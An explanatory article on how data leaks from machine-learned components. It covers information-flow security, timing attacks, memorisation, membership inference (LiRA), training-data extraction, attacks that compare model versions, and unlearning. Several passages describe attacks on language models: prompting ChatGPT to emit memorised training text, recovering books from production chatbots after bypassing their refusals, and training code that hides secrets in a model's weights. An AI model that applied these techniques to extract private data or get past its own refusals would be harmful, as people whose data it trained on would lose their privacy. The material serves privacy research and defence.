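# Information leakage from machine-learned components: how training and learned features carry data into outputs and timings

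## How does ordinary software leak information, and what changes when a part is learned?

Information leakage from machine-learned components is the disclosure of data through parts of a computer system that engineers built by fitting numbers to examples instead of writing rules. Spam filters, face recognisers and chatbots all contain such parts. The data at risk may be one of the examples, such as an email or a medical note, or something a user has just typed. An outsider may find it in the system's answer or infer it from how long the answer took or the size of the message that carried it.

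Leakage here means that someone learns about data they had no permission to see. Machine learning also uses the word for a statistical error that discloses nothing, in which test examples contaminate the training data, so that a model scores better in testing than it will in use.

Computer scientists studied how ordinary programs leak information decades before learned components became common, and their account is the best starting point for understanding how learned ones leak.

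### How a program gives away a secret

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to a service program that somebody else owns. The confinement problem is to run that program so that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Access controls can keep the program out of files it has no right to open, but they do not protect data the customer has given it. Lampson noted that the program could write the data to a file the owner can read, encode a few bits in the bill it issues, or vary its load on the machine so that another program can read the signal from the machine's performance. Lampson called a route of this last sort, never meant for communication, a covert channel. The more common term now is side channel, which means a leak through something other than the intended output, whether or not anybody planned it.

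Information flows, in the broad sense, whenever something observable depends on a piece of data, and copying the data is the simplest case. In the short programs below, `secret` is a private value, either 0 or 1, and an outsider sees whatever the program prints.

An explicit flow copies the value:

```
secret := read_private_file()
public := secret
print(public)
```

An implicit flow copies nothing. The secret decides which branch of the program runs, and the outsider works backwards from the result. The example comes, lightly adapted, from Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*:

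```
public := 1
if secret = 0 then public := 0
print(public)
```

The program always prints the value of the secret, although no line assigns the secret to anything. When the secret is 1, the assignment inside the branch never runs, but the printed 1 still reveals the secret. A monitor that checks only the assignments a program executes will therefore miss this leak in half of the cases.

In a timing flow the printed output is the same every time:

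```
result := 0
if secret = 1 then do_long_calculation()
print(result)
```

A program that prints 0 whatever the secret is can still reveal the secret if its running time depends on it. Kocher's 1996 paper, *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, showed that such timing differences can expose an entire cryptographic key. The vulnerable code loops through the bits of the key and performs an extra multiplication only where a bit is 1. An attacker who has already worked out the early bits can calculate how long the loop should have spent on them for each message. The attacker then guesses the next bit and subtracts the time that guess implies from each measurement. The remaining times vary less when the guess is right. With 250 timings from an ordinary personal computer, this comparison picked the right candidate for a small piece of the key in 2,168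 of 2,450 trials.

Random delays give only limited protection against timing attacks. Kocher calculated that if 1,000 timings are enough to break a system whose running time varies by 10 milliseconds, adding random delays that vary by one second raises the number needed to about ten million. That is more than most attackers could gather, but a small security margin by the standards of cryptography. Kocher preferred to multiply each message by a secret random number before the calculation, so that the attacker no longer knows what number the code is processing.

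### Rules for following a secret through a program

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave the subject its bookkeeping. Every variable carries a security label, a tag that fixes who may see its contents. The labels form a lattice, which means that some labels are stricter than others and that any two have a least strict label covering both. If a program computes a total from a medical record and a financial one, the total may go only to a place with clearance for both kinds. Writing $\ell(a)$ for the label of $a$, $\oplus$ for the combination of labels and $\rightarrow$ for "may flow to", an assignment $b := f(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ is secure only if

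$$\ell(a_1) \oplus \cdots \oplus \ell(a_n) \rightarrow \ell(b).$$

For a branch, the scheme also requires that the condition's label be allowed to flow to every variable that either arm could change, which is how it catches implicit flows.

Denning and Denning then set out how a compiler, the tool that translates a program into machine instructions, could apply the rule to a program's text before the program ran. Their check is deliberately cautious. It rejects `if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z` wherever `z` must not reach `y`, although that line can never copy `z`. An exact test is impossible in general, because it would have to decide whether an arbitrary program halts. By accepting false alarms, the check can cover every possible run at once. It does not cover leaks through timing, because Denning had left covert channels out of the model.

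The lattice governs steps inside a program. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, stated the goal from the outside instead. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does, using a given set of commands, has any effect on what the second group sees. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, put this as a comparison of two histories:

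$$\text{test}(\alpha, a) = \text{test}(\text{purge}(\alpha, \text{dom}(a)), a).$$

Here $\alpha$ is everything users have done so far, $a$ is an action by the observer, $\text{dom}(a)$ is the observer's security domain, and $\text{test}$ is the output the observer gets. The function $\text{purge}$ deletes every past action by users who must not influence the observer. If the output is the same with and without those actions, the observer learns nothing from them.

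To test a single program, an analyst runs it twice with the same public input but different secrets, and checks whether an outsider could tell the runs apart. The explicit and implicit programs above fail this test. The timing program passes if the outsider sees only the screen, but fails if the outsider can also time the runs. This is why Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, hold that a system protects confidentiality only relative to a model of what attackers can observe.

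Sabelfeld and Myers also describe a practical problem they call label creep, which matters a good deal for learned components. A result inherits the strictest label among its inputs, so in a system that updates labels as it runs, the labels tend to become stricter over time. Eventually the system marks nearly everything as too sensitive for its intended readers. They regard label creep as the reason such systems are too restrictive for general use.

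### A faulty path: ChatGPT in March 2023

Many leaks in AI products have nothing to do with learning. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that connected the company's servers to a cache, which stores user information for fast access so that the servers query the main database less often.

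The library reused a pool of connections. Requests went into one queue and replies came out of another. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could collect it. Usually the leftover data had the wrong type and the user got an error message. Sometimes the type matched, and the server accepted another person's data as a valid answer. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI had changed its server in a way that caused a spike in cancellations, and from then on each connection had a small chance of returning the wrong data.

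The same bug may have exposed payment details for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI thought others had seen extremely few people's data, because a viewer had to open a misdirected email or visit a particular account page during those hours.

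In Denning's terms, this was an explicit flow from one user to another, through a connection that should have kept them apart. Engineers could identify the steps that caused it. They patched the library, added a check that the cached data belong to the person asking, and searched the logs for the people affected. The language model did not contribute to the fault and did not need retraining.

### What a learned component consists of

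A model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. A simple spam filter might count the exclamation marks and links in an email, multiply each count by its own weight and add the results. The counts are features, meaning properties of the input that the calculation uses. Engineers write the multiplication and addition, and training sets the weights.

The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent, which Nicolas Papernot summarised at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019). The procedure takes a small batch of examples, measures the model's error on them, computes the gradient (how the error would change if each weight moved slightly) and shifts the weights to lower the error. It then repeats these steps with the next batch.

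Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and predicts $w \times x$. Training starts at $w = 1$ with an example where $x = 2$ and the correct answer is 6. The model predicts 2, so the squared error is 16 and the gradient is $2(2-6)\times 2 = -16$. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to $1 + 1.6 = 2.6$. A second example, with $x = 1$ and a correct answer of 1, lowers it to 2.28. The finished model contains only the number 2.28, which depends on both examples.

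A neural network stacks many such calculations in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and each list computed inside the network is a representation of the input. Later layers work from these representations, not from the raw text or image, so they use features that training has produced.

*Sequence Modeling* (Mueller, 2026) defines a language model as a system that produces probabilities over sequences of tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To write a sentence, the model computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

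Developers first pretrain a modern language model, fitting its weights to an enormous general collection of text. Post-training then adjusts the weights through fine-tuning on smaller, more specific datasets and through reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. Developers increasingly seek capability gains through post-training, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a news story on the international report of that name. Once deployed, the model runs inside a product alongside filters, caches and logs. Its weights normally stay fixed during inference, when it answers users.

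### A counter that gives away a PIN

A language model small enough to check by hand shows how a secret gets into such a system. It learns from four messages:

- my PIN is 4921
- my bus is late
- my sister is late
- the shop is closed

The program counts which word follows each sequence of three words. To predict, it looks up the last three words and returns the word that most often followed them.

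```
for each run of four words a b c d: count[a b c][d] += 1
to continue a b c: return the d with the largest count[a b c][d]
```

The counter returns "late" after "my bus is" and "4921" after "my PIN is". It gives "4921" a probability of 100% because "my PIN is" appeared once in its training data, followed by that number. The code doesn't contain the word "PIN", and no line is written specifically to reveal a number. The same line completes both sentences. If the message had read "my PIN is 7350", the same code would return "7350", so the counter fails the two-run comparison with that message as the secret.

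The size of the leak depends on the training data and on which outputs an outsider can see, as well as on the code. If nine more people had written "my PIN is wrong", the counter's top prediction would be "wrong", and an outsider who sees only top predictions would never see 4921. An outsider who can see the probabilities would find 4921 listed at one in ten, while a blind guess at a four-digit PIN succeeds one time in ten thousand.

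Denning's rules detect this flow, because the counts depend on the messages and the prediction depends on the counts. But the table takes on the combined label of all the messages, and so does every prediction made from it, including "late". Only a person with permission to read all four messages could use the counter at all. This is an extreme case of label creep. The check cannot separate harmless predictions from harmful ones because it examines only the program's text, which is the same for both.

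A learned component can leak information while doing exactly what its author asked, so there may be no faulty step to patch, as there was in the redis-py library. Lampson's rules for confinement begin by requiring that a confined program be memoryless, meaning that it cannot keep information from one call to the next. A trained model keeps information from its training data in every call, and it would be useless otherwise. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on software with learned parts, attributes most attacks on such systems to the practice of fitting models to data without a clear specification of what they should do.

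### What learning changes

A counter stores each entry in its own row of the table, so somebody who knew to look could delete the entry for "my PIN is". Gradient training leaves no such row, because the weights depend on every training record at once. In the one-weight model above, changing the first correct answer from 6 to 7 moves the final weight from 2.28 to 2.6, and neither number contains a part that belongs to the first example. Large models have billions of weights, and each batch of text may shift most of them a little. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023) observe in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* that training also typically ignores who owns a record and who may read it, and that a single model then often serves all users. The weights' dependence on a record does not mean that an outsider can recover it. That has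 to be tested by experiment, because nobody can settle it by reading the code.

The other change is that training, rather than the programmer, determines which properties of the input affect the output. The counter's author chose to use only the last three words, whereas a neural network's designer chooses the inputs and what the output should predict. *Security and Privacy* gives the example of models that predict a customer's pregnancy from purchase records, sometimes before the customer knows. The records need not contain a field for pregnancy that a designer could label as secret, but the output can still depend on pregnancy through whatever combination of purchases lowered the error in training.

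## How does a training record show up in a model's output?

Each training step makes a model a little better on the records in that step, and the improvement can be large enough for an outsider to notice. The one-weight model from the previous section is a small example. Its first training step cut the squared error on the first record ($x = 2$, correct answer 6) from 16 to 0.64, and the step on the second record raised that error only to about 2.07. If training had left the first record out, the weight would have stayed at 1 and the error at 16. Anyone who knows the record can therefore query the finished model with $x = 2$ and tell whether training included it, because the model outputs 4.56 if it did and 2 if it did not.

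Training lowers an error called the loss. A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a training step that lowers the loss on a sentence also makes the model more likely to write that sentence.

Repetition strengthens the effect. If the model trained on the first record again, the weight would move from 2.28 to about 2.86 and the error on that record would fall to 0.08. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier measurements on language models, which found that more text can be recovered when the training data contains more copies of it and when the model is larger.

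If thousands of records share a pattern, removing one barely changes the model. But if only one record contains a fact, anything the model learned about it came from that record. A rare record therefore has the largest individual effect on the model, although repeated text is the easiest to extract word for word.

In *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, Shmatikov and Song point out that large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, and argue that this spare capacity lets them retain much more about their training data than the task needs. Someone who supplies the training code can deliberately exploit this capacity. In an earlier experiment, Song and Shmatikov's team added meaningless inputs to a training set, with labels that encoded secret data. The model did its normal job as well as before, and anyone who knew the meaningless inputs could read the secrets out of its answers.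 This is an instance of Lampson's confinement problem, with the weights as the covert channel.

### Why accuracy may require memorisation

Engineers might hope to train a model that keeps the general patterns and drops the individual cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a mathematical reason to doubt that they can do so without losing accuracy. His definition of memorisation compares training with and without one example:

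$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $S$ the dataset, $S^{\setminus i}$ the same dataset without example $i$, and $h$ the trained model. If 95% of models trained with a photograph label it correctly, but only 20% of those trained without it do, its memorisation score is 0.75.

Feldman starts from the fact that real categories are mixtures of many subtypes, most of them rare. Photographs of birds, for example, include common species in plain view and many rare species at unusual angles. Any dataset will contain many subtypes that appear exactly once. Some of these single examples are outliers that won't help with future cases. Others represent a subtype that makes up perhaps one in $n$ of all future cases, where $n$ is the size of the dataset, and learning the label of that one example improves accuracy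 on the whole subtype. One example is not enough to tell the two kinds apart, so a learner has to fit them all to get the benefit.

He also calculated how much error a learner adds by not fitting examples that are the only one of their subtype. Suppose 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 subtypes whose frequencies follow a standard long-tailed curve, where the second most common is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their subtype. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to its expected error, where $n$ is the number of examples. A learner that fits none of them ends up about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible learner, whose error would be about 15%.

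The theory covers labels, though, and a label contains much less information than a record. A classifier can learn that one strange photograph shows an owl without storing the photograph. The result also depends on the data having a long tail and on single examples being hard to predict from the rest. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites later proofs with similar conclusions but finds it unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare cases also helps a model handle new combinations of features. These results don't show that a language model needs to memorise personal details such as phone numbers, but they suggest that a training method can't easily separate the rare details a model needs from those it could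 lose.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that somebody's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

The obvious attack is to guess that a record was in the training set whenever the model's loss on it is low. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) reports that this attack was right 60% of the time on an image classifier, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident, only 48% of its guesses were right. Some images are easy, and a model does well on them whether or not they were in its training set.

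What an attacker needs to know is how well the model *would* have done on this particular record without training on it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that by training substitutes for the target, known as shadow models. Their Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, works as follows:

1. Train many shadow models on data similar to the target's, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
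2. Ask each shadow model for the probability $p$ that it gives to the record's correct answer, and convert this to a score, $\log(p/(1-p))$. The conversion makes the scores follow a bell curve fairly closely.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores of the models that had the record (mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$, variance $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$) and another to the scores of those that did not ($\mu_{\text{out}}$, $\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$).
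4. Query the target model with the record and compute its score $s$ in the same way.
5. Compare how well the two distributions explain $s$:

$$\Lambda=\frac{p(s\mid\mathcal N(\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}}))}{p(s\mid\mathcal N(\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}}))}.$$

Suppose the scores average 4 with the record and 1 without it, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the target scores 3.5. That score is about 20 times as likely from a model that trained on the record. For an easy record, the two score distributions are nearly the same, so this ratio stays near 1 and the attacker learns almost nothing.

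The procedure resembles the two-run test for noninterference, but it is statistical. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the records, so the attacker can learn little from one run with the record and one without, and has to compare the spread of results across runs of each kind. This takes a lot of compute. A less demanding variant trains shadow models only without the record, so the attacker can prepare them before choosing a target. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, this variant found at most 20% fewer members than the full attack with the same number of shadow models, when both were allowed to wrongly flag one in a thousand non-members.

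### Why false accusations matter so much

An attack's true-positive rate is the share of members it correctly identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly flags as members. Suppose an attacker has a list of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in a hospital's training data. A loose attack with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40% flags 600 members and 39,600 others. Only 1.5% of the people it flags are members, so the attacker learns almost nothing about any one person. A strict attack with a true-positive rate of just 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.01% flags 50 members and about 10 others, so about five in six of the people it flags were in the training data.

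Average accuracy ranks these attacks in the wrong order. On a list with equal numbers of members and non-members, the loose attack is right 60% of the time and the strict one about 52%. Carlini and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. At 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, while the low-loss attack identified essentially none. On a small language model trained on Wikipedia text, LiRA identified 1.4%.

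Developers who can't train hundreds of shadow models may be able to use the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data as a warning sign. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a strong relationship between this ratio and LiRA's success. However, the ratio is a single figure for the whole model, so it can't be used to identify which records are at risk.

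### Getting the text back

Data extraction goes further than membership inference, because the attacker recovers the content of a record. Nicholas Carlini and co-authors introduced an early test for this risk in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). They planted made-up secrets, called canaries, in the training data and checked how strongly the trained model favoured them over alternatives in the same format. They used the test on a model trained on billions of sequences for Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email.

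Researchers score a canary by its exposure. If $\mathcal Y$ is the set of possible secrets and the model ranks the true one in position $r$ by likelihood, then

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|\mathcal Y|-\log_2 r.$$

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so a canary ranked first has an exposure of about 13.3 bits. A canary ranked 5,000th, about where a random ranking would put it on average, has an exposure of 1 bit. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) plants codes in fine-tuning data and uses exposure to detect traces too weak to appear in generated text. It measures recovery separately, since a code can rank first among the candidates without the model generating it.

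Canaries let developers test their own models, but outsiders can also extract training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a kind of request that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and sometimes write out passages from its training data. They checked the output against nine terabytes of web text and counted only matches of at least 50 tokens. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as email addresses and phone numbers.

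The attack was specific to that model, and the team told OpenAI about it before publishing. In a follow-up experiment that remains more relevant, the researchers prompted ChatGPT with the beginnings of the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered. It completed only 3.5% of them, while a sibling model with less chatbot training completed 75%. Chatbot training had made the memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it from the weights. A developer who had tested only with ordinary prompts would have concluded that the model had memorised very little.

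### What recent models give up

Books have since become the main test material. They are not secret, but they are useful for testing because researchers can compare a model's output with the full text, and copyright lawsuits have made it important to know whether models reproduce them.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would write exactly the next 50:

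$$p_z=\prod_{t=51}^{100}\Pr(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}).$$

Because these probabilities are multiplied together, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would still produce the whole passage only 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, then slid the window along the book ten characters at a time. On a random sample from the book collection, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages. But it had memorised nearly all of *1984* and of the first Harry Potter novel. In the Harry Potter novel, 43% of the text lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the figure was 0.12%.

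Commercial chatbots add refusals and output filters, and attackers cannot see their probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, nevertheless recovered long stretches of books from four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening passage, asked for a continuation and kept asking. Only near-exact passages of at least 100 words counted. For the first Harry Potter novel, the best run on each model gave these results:

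| Model | Share of the book recovered | Initial refusals bypassed? | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The settings differed from model to model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. They also come from a highly favourable case, since most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less. Newer models have since replaced all four. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter, which again is little evidence of what its weights contain. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and the procedure failed at the first step on all four.

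### When does a match count?

A model can also produce a real sentence by chance, or because the sentence is predictable, and some extraction claims have not allowed for this. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose running every extraction test twice, once on training text and once on comparable text that the model cannot have trained on. If $N$ control passages get scores and a suspect passage gets the score $s$, they compute

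$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls scoring at least } s}{N+1}.$$

If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the suspect, $\hat p$ is 0.5%. Claiming memorisation only when $\hat p$ is below a chosen threshold keeps the rate of false claims below that threshold, provided the controls resemble the suspects.

The check matters most for short passages. The language model OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, correctly continued 7.54% of Wikipedia training passages for ten tokens, and 1.84% of passages written after its training. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore prediction rather than memorisation. For 50-token passages from books, the controls were so improbable that a passage could count as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B even if the model had only a one in $10^{27}$ chance of generating it. Repeated prompting would never produce such a passage in practice,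 so the researchers call text "extractable" only if it will almost certainly appear within a realistic number of attempts.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, applies similar standards to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a much-noticed study which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The study counted matches of only five words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It pooled 100 outputs for each excerpt, which produced about a hundred times as much text as the book, and its prompts contained detailed plot summaries that often shared phrases with the original. Cooper co-authored the rival book studies and so is not neutral, but the objection to five-word matches is hard to answer. Cooper accepts the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as real extraction.

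### Lee Luda

The best-known case of private messages appearing in a chatbot's replies did not require an attack. The South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, in December 2020. The company withdrew it within weeks, after complaints about hateful remarks and about replies that seemed to contain real people's names and addresses.

The country's Personal Information Protection Commission published its findings in April 2021 and fined the company 103.3 million won, then a little over $90,000. Scatter Lab had collected KakaoTalk messages through two other apps, one of which analysed users' romantic conversations. It used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people to develop the chatbot, without removing or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. When they logged in, users agreed to a general line about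 developing new services, but the commission ruled that this did not cover a chatbot. It also found that the company had collected data from children under 14 without their parents' consent and posted sample conversations containing names on GitHub.

The chatbot Lee Luda leaked data in an older way than ChatGPT did, by copying sentences from a database. Scatter Lab had stored about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties and trained a model to pick one as each reply. In Denning's terms, this copying is an explicit flow. The company could stop it by deleting the database, but removing a sentence from a model's weights would have been harder.

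### Weak membership inference, successful extraction

Some researchers doubt that membership inference is much of a threat to very large language models. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) review the evidence in *Beyond Data Privacy* and conclude that, under rigorous tests, the usual attacks on pretraining data do no better than guessing. Many earlier successes came from tests that compared text from before a model's cut-off date with text from after it, so an attack could do well by recognising newer topics instead of detecting membership. Du and colleagues attribute the poor results to models usually processing each pretraining record only once, and to the variety of the data, which dilutes the influence of any single record. They find that attacks are markedly more effective on fine-tuned models, which train repeatedly on smaller datasets.

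Most of those attacks saved compute by not using shadow models, so a stronger attack might still have succeeded. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by training more than 4,000 shadow models with up to a billion weights each. They reported the AUC, the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under normal training conditions LiRA beat guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Repetition raised the AUC, from 0.62 to 0.74 when a model of 44 million weights trained twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it.

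These results support the sceptics on typical pretraining data, at least for models of this size. An outsider could hardly afford thousands of training runs to attack a commercial model, and even with that many, this attack did poorly. The results do not show that large models retain no training data, because membership inference and extraction measure different things. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be members, Hayes and colleagues found that 713 were, but they could not practically extract any of them. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

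A record can be detectable as training data even if the model will almost certainly never write it. Suppose training on a record raises the probability of each token in a 50-token passage from 30% to 40%. The whole passage becomes nearly two million times likelier, which a comparison with shadow models could well detect, but its probability is still only about one in $10^{20}$. A model may also reproduce a text whose membership is hard to detect. If a famous passage appears in a thousand training documents, removing one of them changes the model very little, so LiRA should struggle to tell whether that document was there. The model may still reproduce the passage, so a poor membership score does not show that a text cannot appear in the output.

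Average accuracy can hide how much an attack reveals about particular people. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first does real harm to anyone. Extraction is also uneven, as *1984* shows. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites published estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, but an author or patient cannot use these estimates to determine whether their own text is included.

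A developer also cannot simply find the few vulnerable records and remove them. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, LiRA often classified the same record differently when only the random order of training changed. Longer records and those seen late in training tended to be easier to identify, but the researchers could not turn these tendencies into a reliable list of vulnerable records. Testing one finished model shows which records that training run exposed, but another run may expose different ones.

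## What does each added training stage reveal?

Developers rarely train a model only once. They update it with newer data, remove records when people ask them to, fine-tune it for particular customers, teach it to hold a conversation and use its answers to train other models. Each stage brings in new data and leaves behind an earlier version of the model. An outsider who has both versions can often learn more by comparing them than by studying either alone.

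### Comparing two versions

*Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2020) studied an attacker who can query two snapshots, or released versions, of the same model. Phone keyboards that suggest the next word can allow this, because their makers regularly retrain the model on recent text and send it to every phone. If a company fine-tunes a public language model on its own emails, any employee who can use the company's version can also download the public one and compare the two.

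The attacker looks for phrases that the new model favours more than the old one did. For the $i$-th token of a phrase, let $p_i$ be the probability that the old model gives it after the tokens that precede it, and $p'_i$ the probability that the new model gives it. The differential score of a phrase of $n$ tokens adds up the increases:

$$DS=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p'_i-p_i).$$

A relative version divides each increase by the old probability:

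$$DS_{\text{rel}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p'_i-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Suppose a word's probability rises from 0.0001 in the old model to 0.02 in the new one. The increase is only 0.0199, but the relative score, which divides the increase by the old probability, is $0.0199/0.0001=199$. If a common word's probability drifts from 0.30 to 0.33 because two training runs never agree exactly, the increase is larger, 0.03, but the relative score is only 0.1. The relative score therefore picks out words that were very unlikely before the update, which are the words most likely to come from the new data. Zanella-Béguelin's team also found it less sensitive to random differences between training runs.

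An attacker cannot score every possible phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens there are $10^{16}$ phrases of four tokens. Beam search avoids most of them by building phrases from left to right:

1. Score every token in the vocabulary as a first word and keep the best $k$.
2. Extend each of these by every possible next token, add the new token's score, and keep the best $k$ of the results.
3. Repeat until the phrases are long enough.

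The researchers began with $k$ equal to the size of the vocabulary and halved it at each step. The search is fast, but it may discard a phrase with ordinary opening words before it reaches the revealing ones.

In one test, researchers trained a small network on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, and a second network on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup about Middle East politics. They ran a search using both networks, starting with the word "Turkey". The second result was "Turkey searched an American plane", a phrase that occurs six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search using only the second network did not rank the phrase in its top 10,000 results. To get it into the top 100, the researchers had to supply the first three of its five words.

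Other phrases were harder to recover, even with both models. To recover "Israel sealed off the occupied lands", which occurred twice, the attacker had to know the first five of its six words. Seven of ten high-scoring phrases that the search returned in the Middle East experiment never appeared in the newsgroup, including "Arab governments invaded Turkey". An attacker who knows nothing about an update can therefore learn its subject with some confidence, but cannot assume that any one phrase is a real quotation.

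The researchers also planted canaries, the made-up secrets described in the previous section. With no hint, they recovered a five-word canary whose words made up only about one in a million of the training tokens. *The Secret Sharer*, which used only one model, failed to find the middle word of a more frequent five-word canary even with the other four words supplied.

When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues retrained a model on the canaries mixed with large amounts of extra public text, a typical canary's score stayed at about 3.04 out of a possible 5, however much text they added. The score fell from 3.27 to 0.26 when the developer instead trained on more public text after the private data and released only the final version. A developer can also show users only the few most likely next words from the updated model, which hides the changes in unlikely words that the attack relies on.

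These experiments used models far smaller than current chatbots. The full attack also needs the complete list of probabilities from both versions of the model. The owner of a commercial service can withhold that list, but anyone can compute it if the developer publishes the weights.

### Deleting a record can expose it

Comparing two versions of a model can also reveal data that were removed from training. European data protection law lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, and a company that complies may retrain its model without those data. Anyone who kept the old model then has two versions whose training data differ only by what the person wanted removed.

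The word counter from the first section is a simple example of this problem. Its table has one row for each of the four messages. If the author of "my PIN is 4921" asks for deletion, the new table has three rows, and comparing it with the old one reveals the missing row. Someone with both tables can therefore find the PIN without knowing which three words to type, as they would need to with only the old table.

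Replacing the old model everywhere at once may be impossible. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues note that some users install updates late and others may have copied the old version.

Machine unlearning means removing a record's influence from a trained model. Exact methods produce the same result as retraining without the record. One such method splits the data into slices, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, so deleting a record requires retraining only the model whose slice held it. This saves computing time but does not protect against the comparison attack, because the outcome is equivalent to full retraining. Approximate methods estimate how a record shifted the weights and adjust them to undo that shift. Zanella-Béguelin's team did not test how well these methods resist a comparison.

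Deleting some people's data from a training set can also expose other people's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight language model, on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted email addresses from the Enron archive, each exactly once. They prompted the model with 25,000 short openings from web pages and collected every training address that appeared in its replies. Then they deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the same prompts. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but other training addresses appeared for the first time. It took four rounds of deletion before the replies contained no training addresses.

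Random differences between training runs could have caused this, so the researchers also retrained models without deleting anything. In all five trials, the models retrained after a deletion revealed more distinct addresses than these comparison models. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect.

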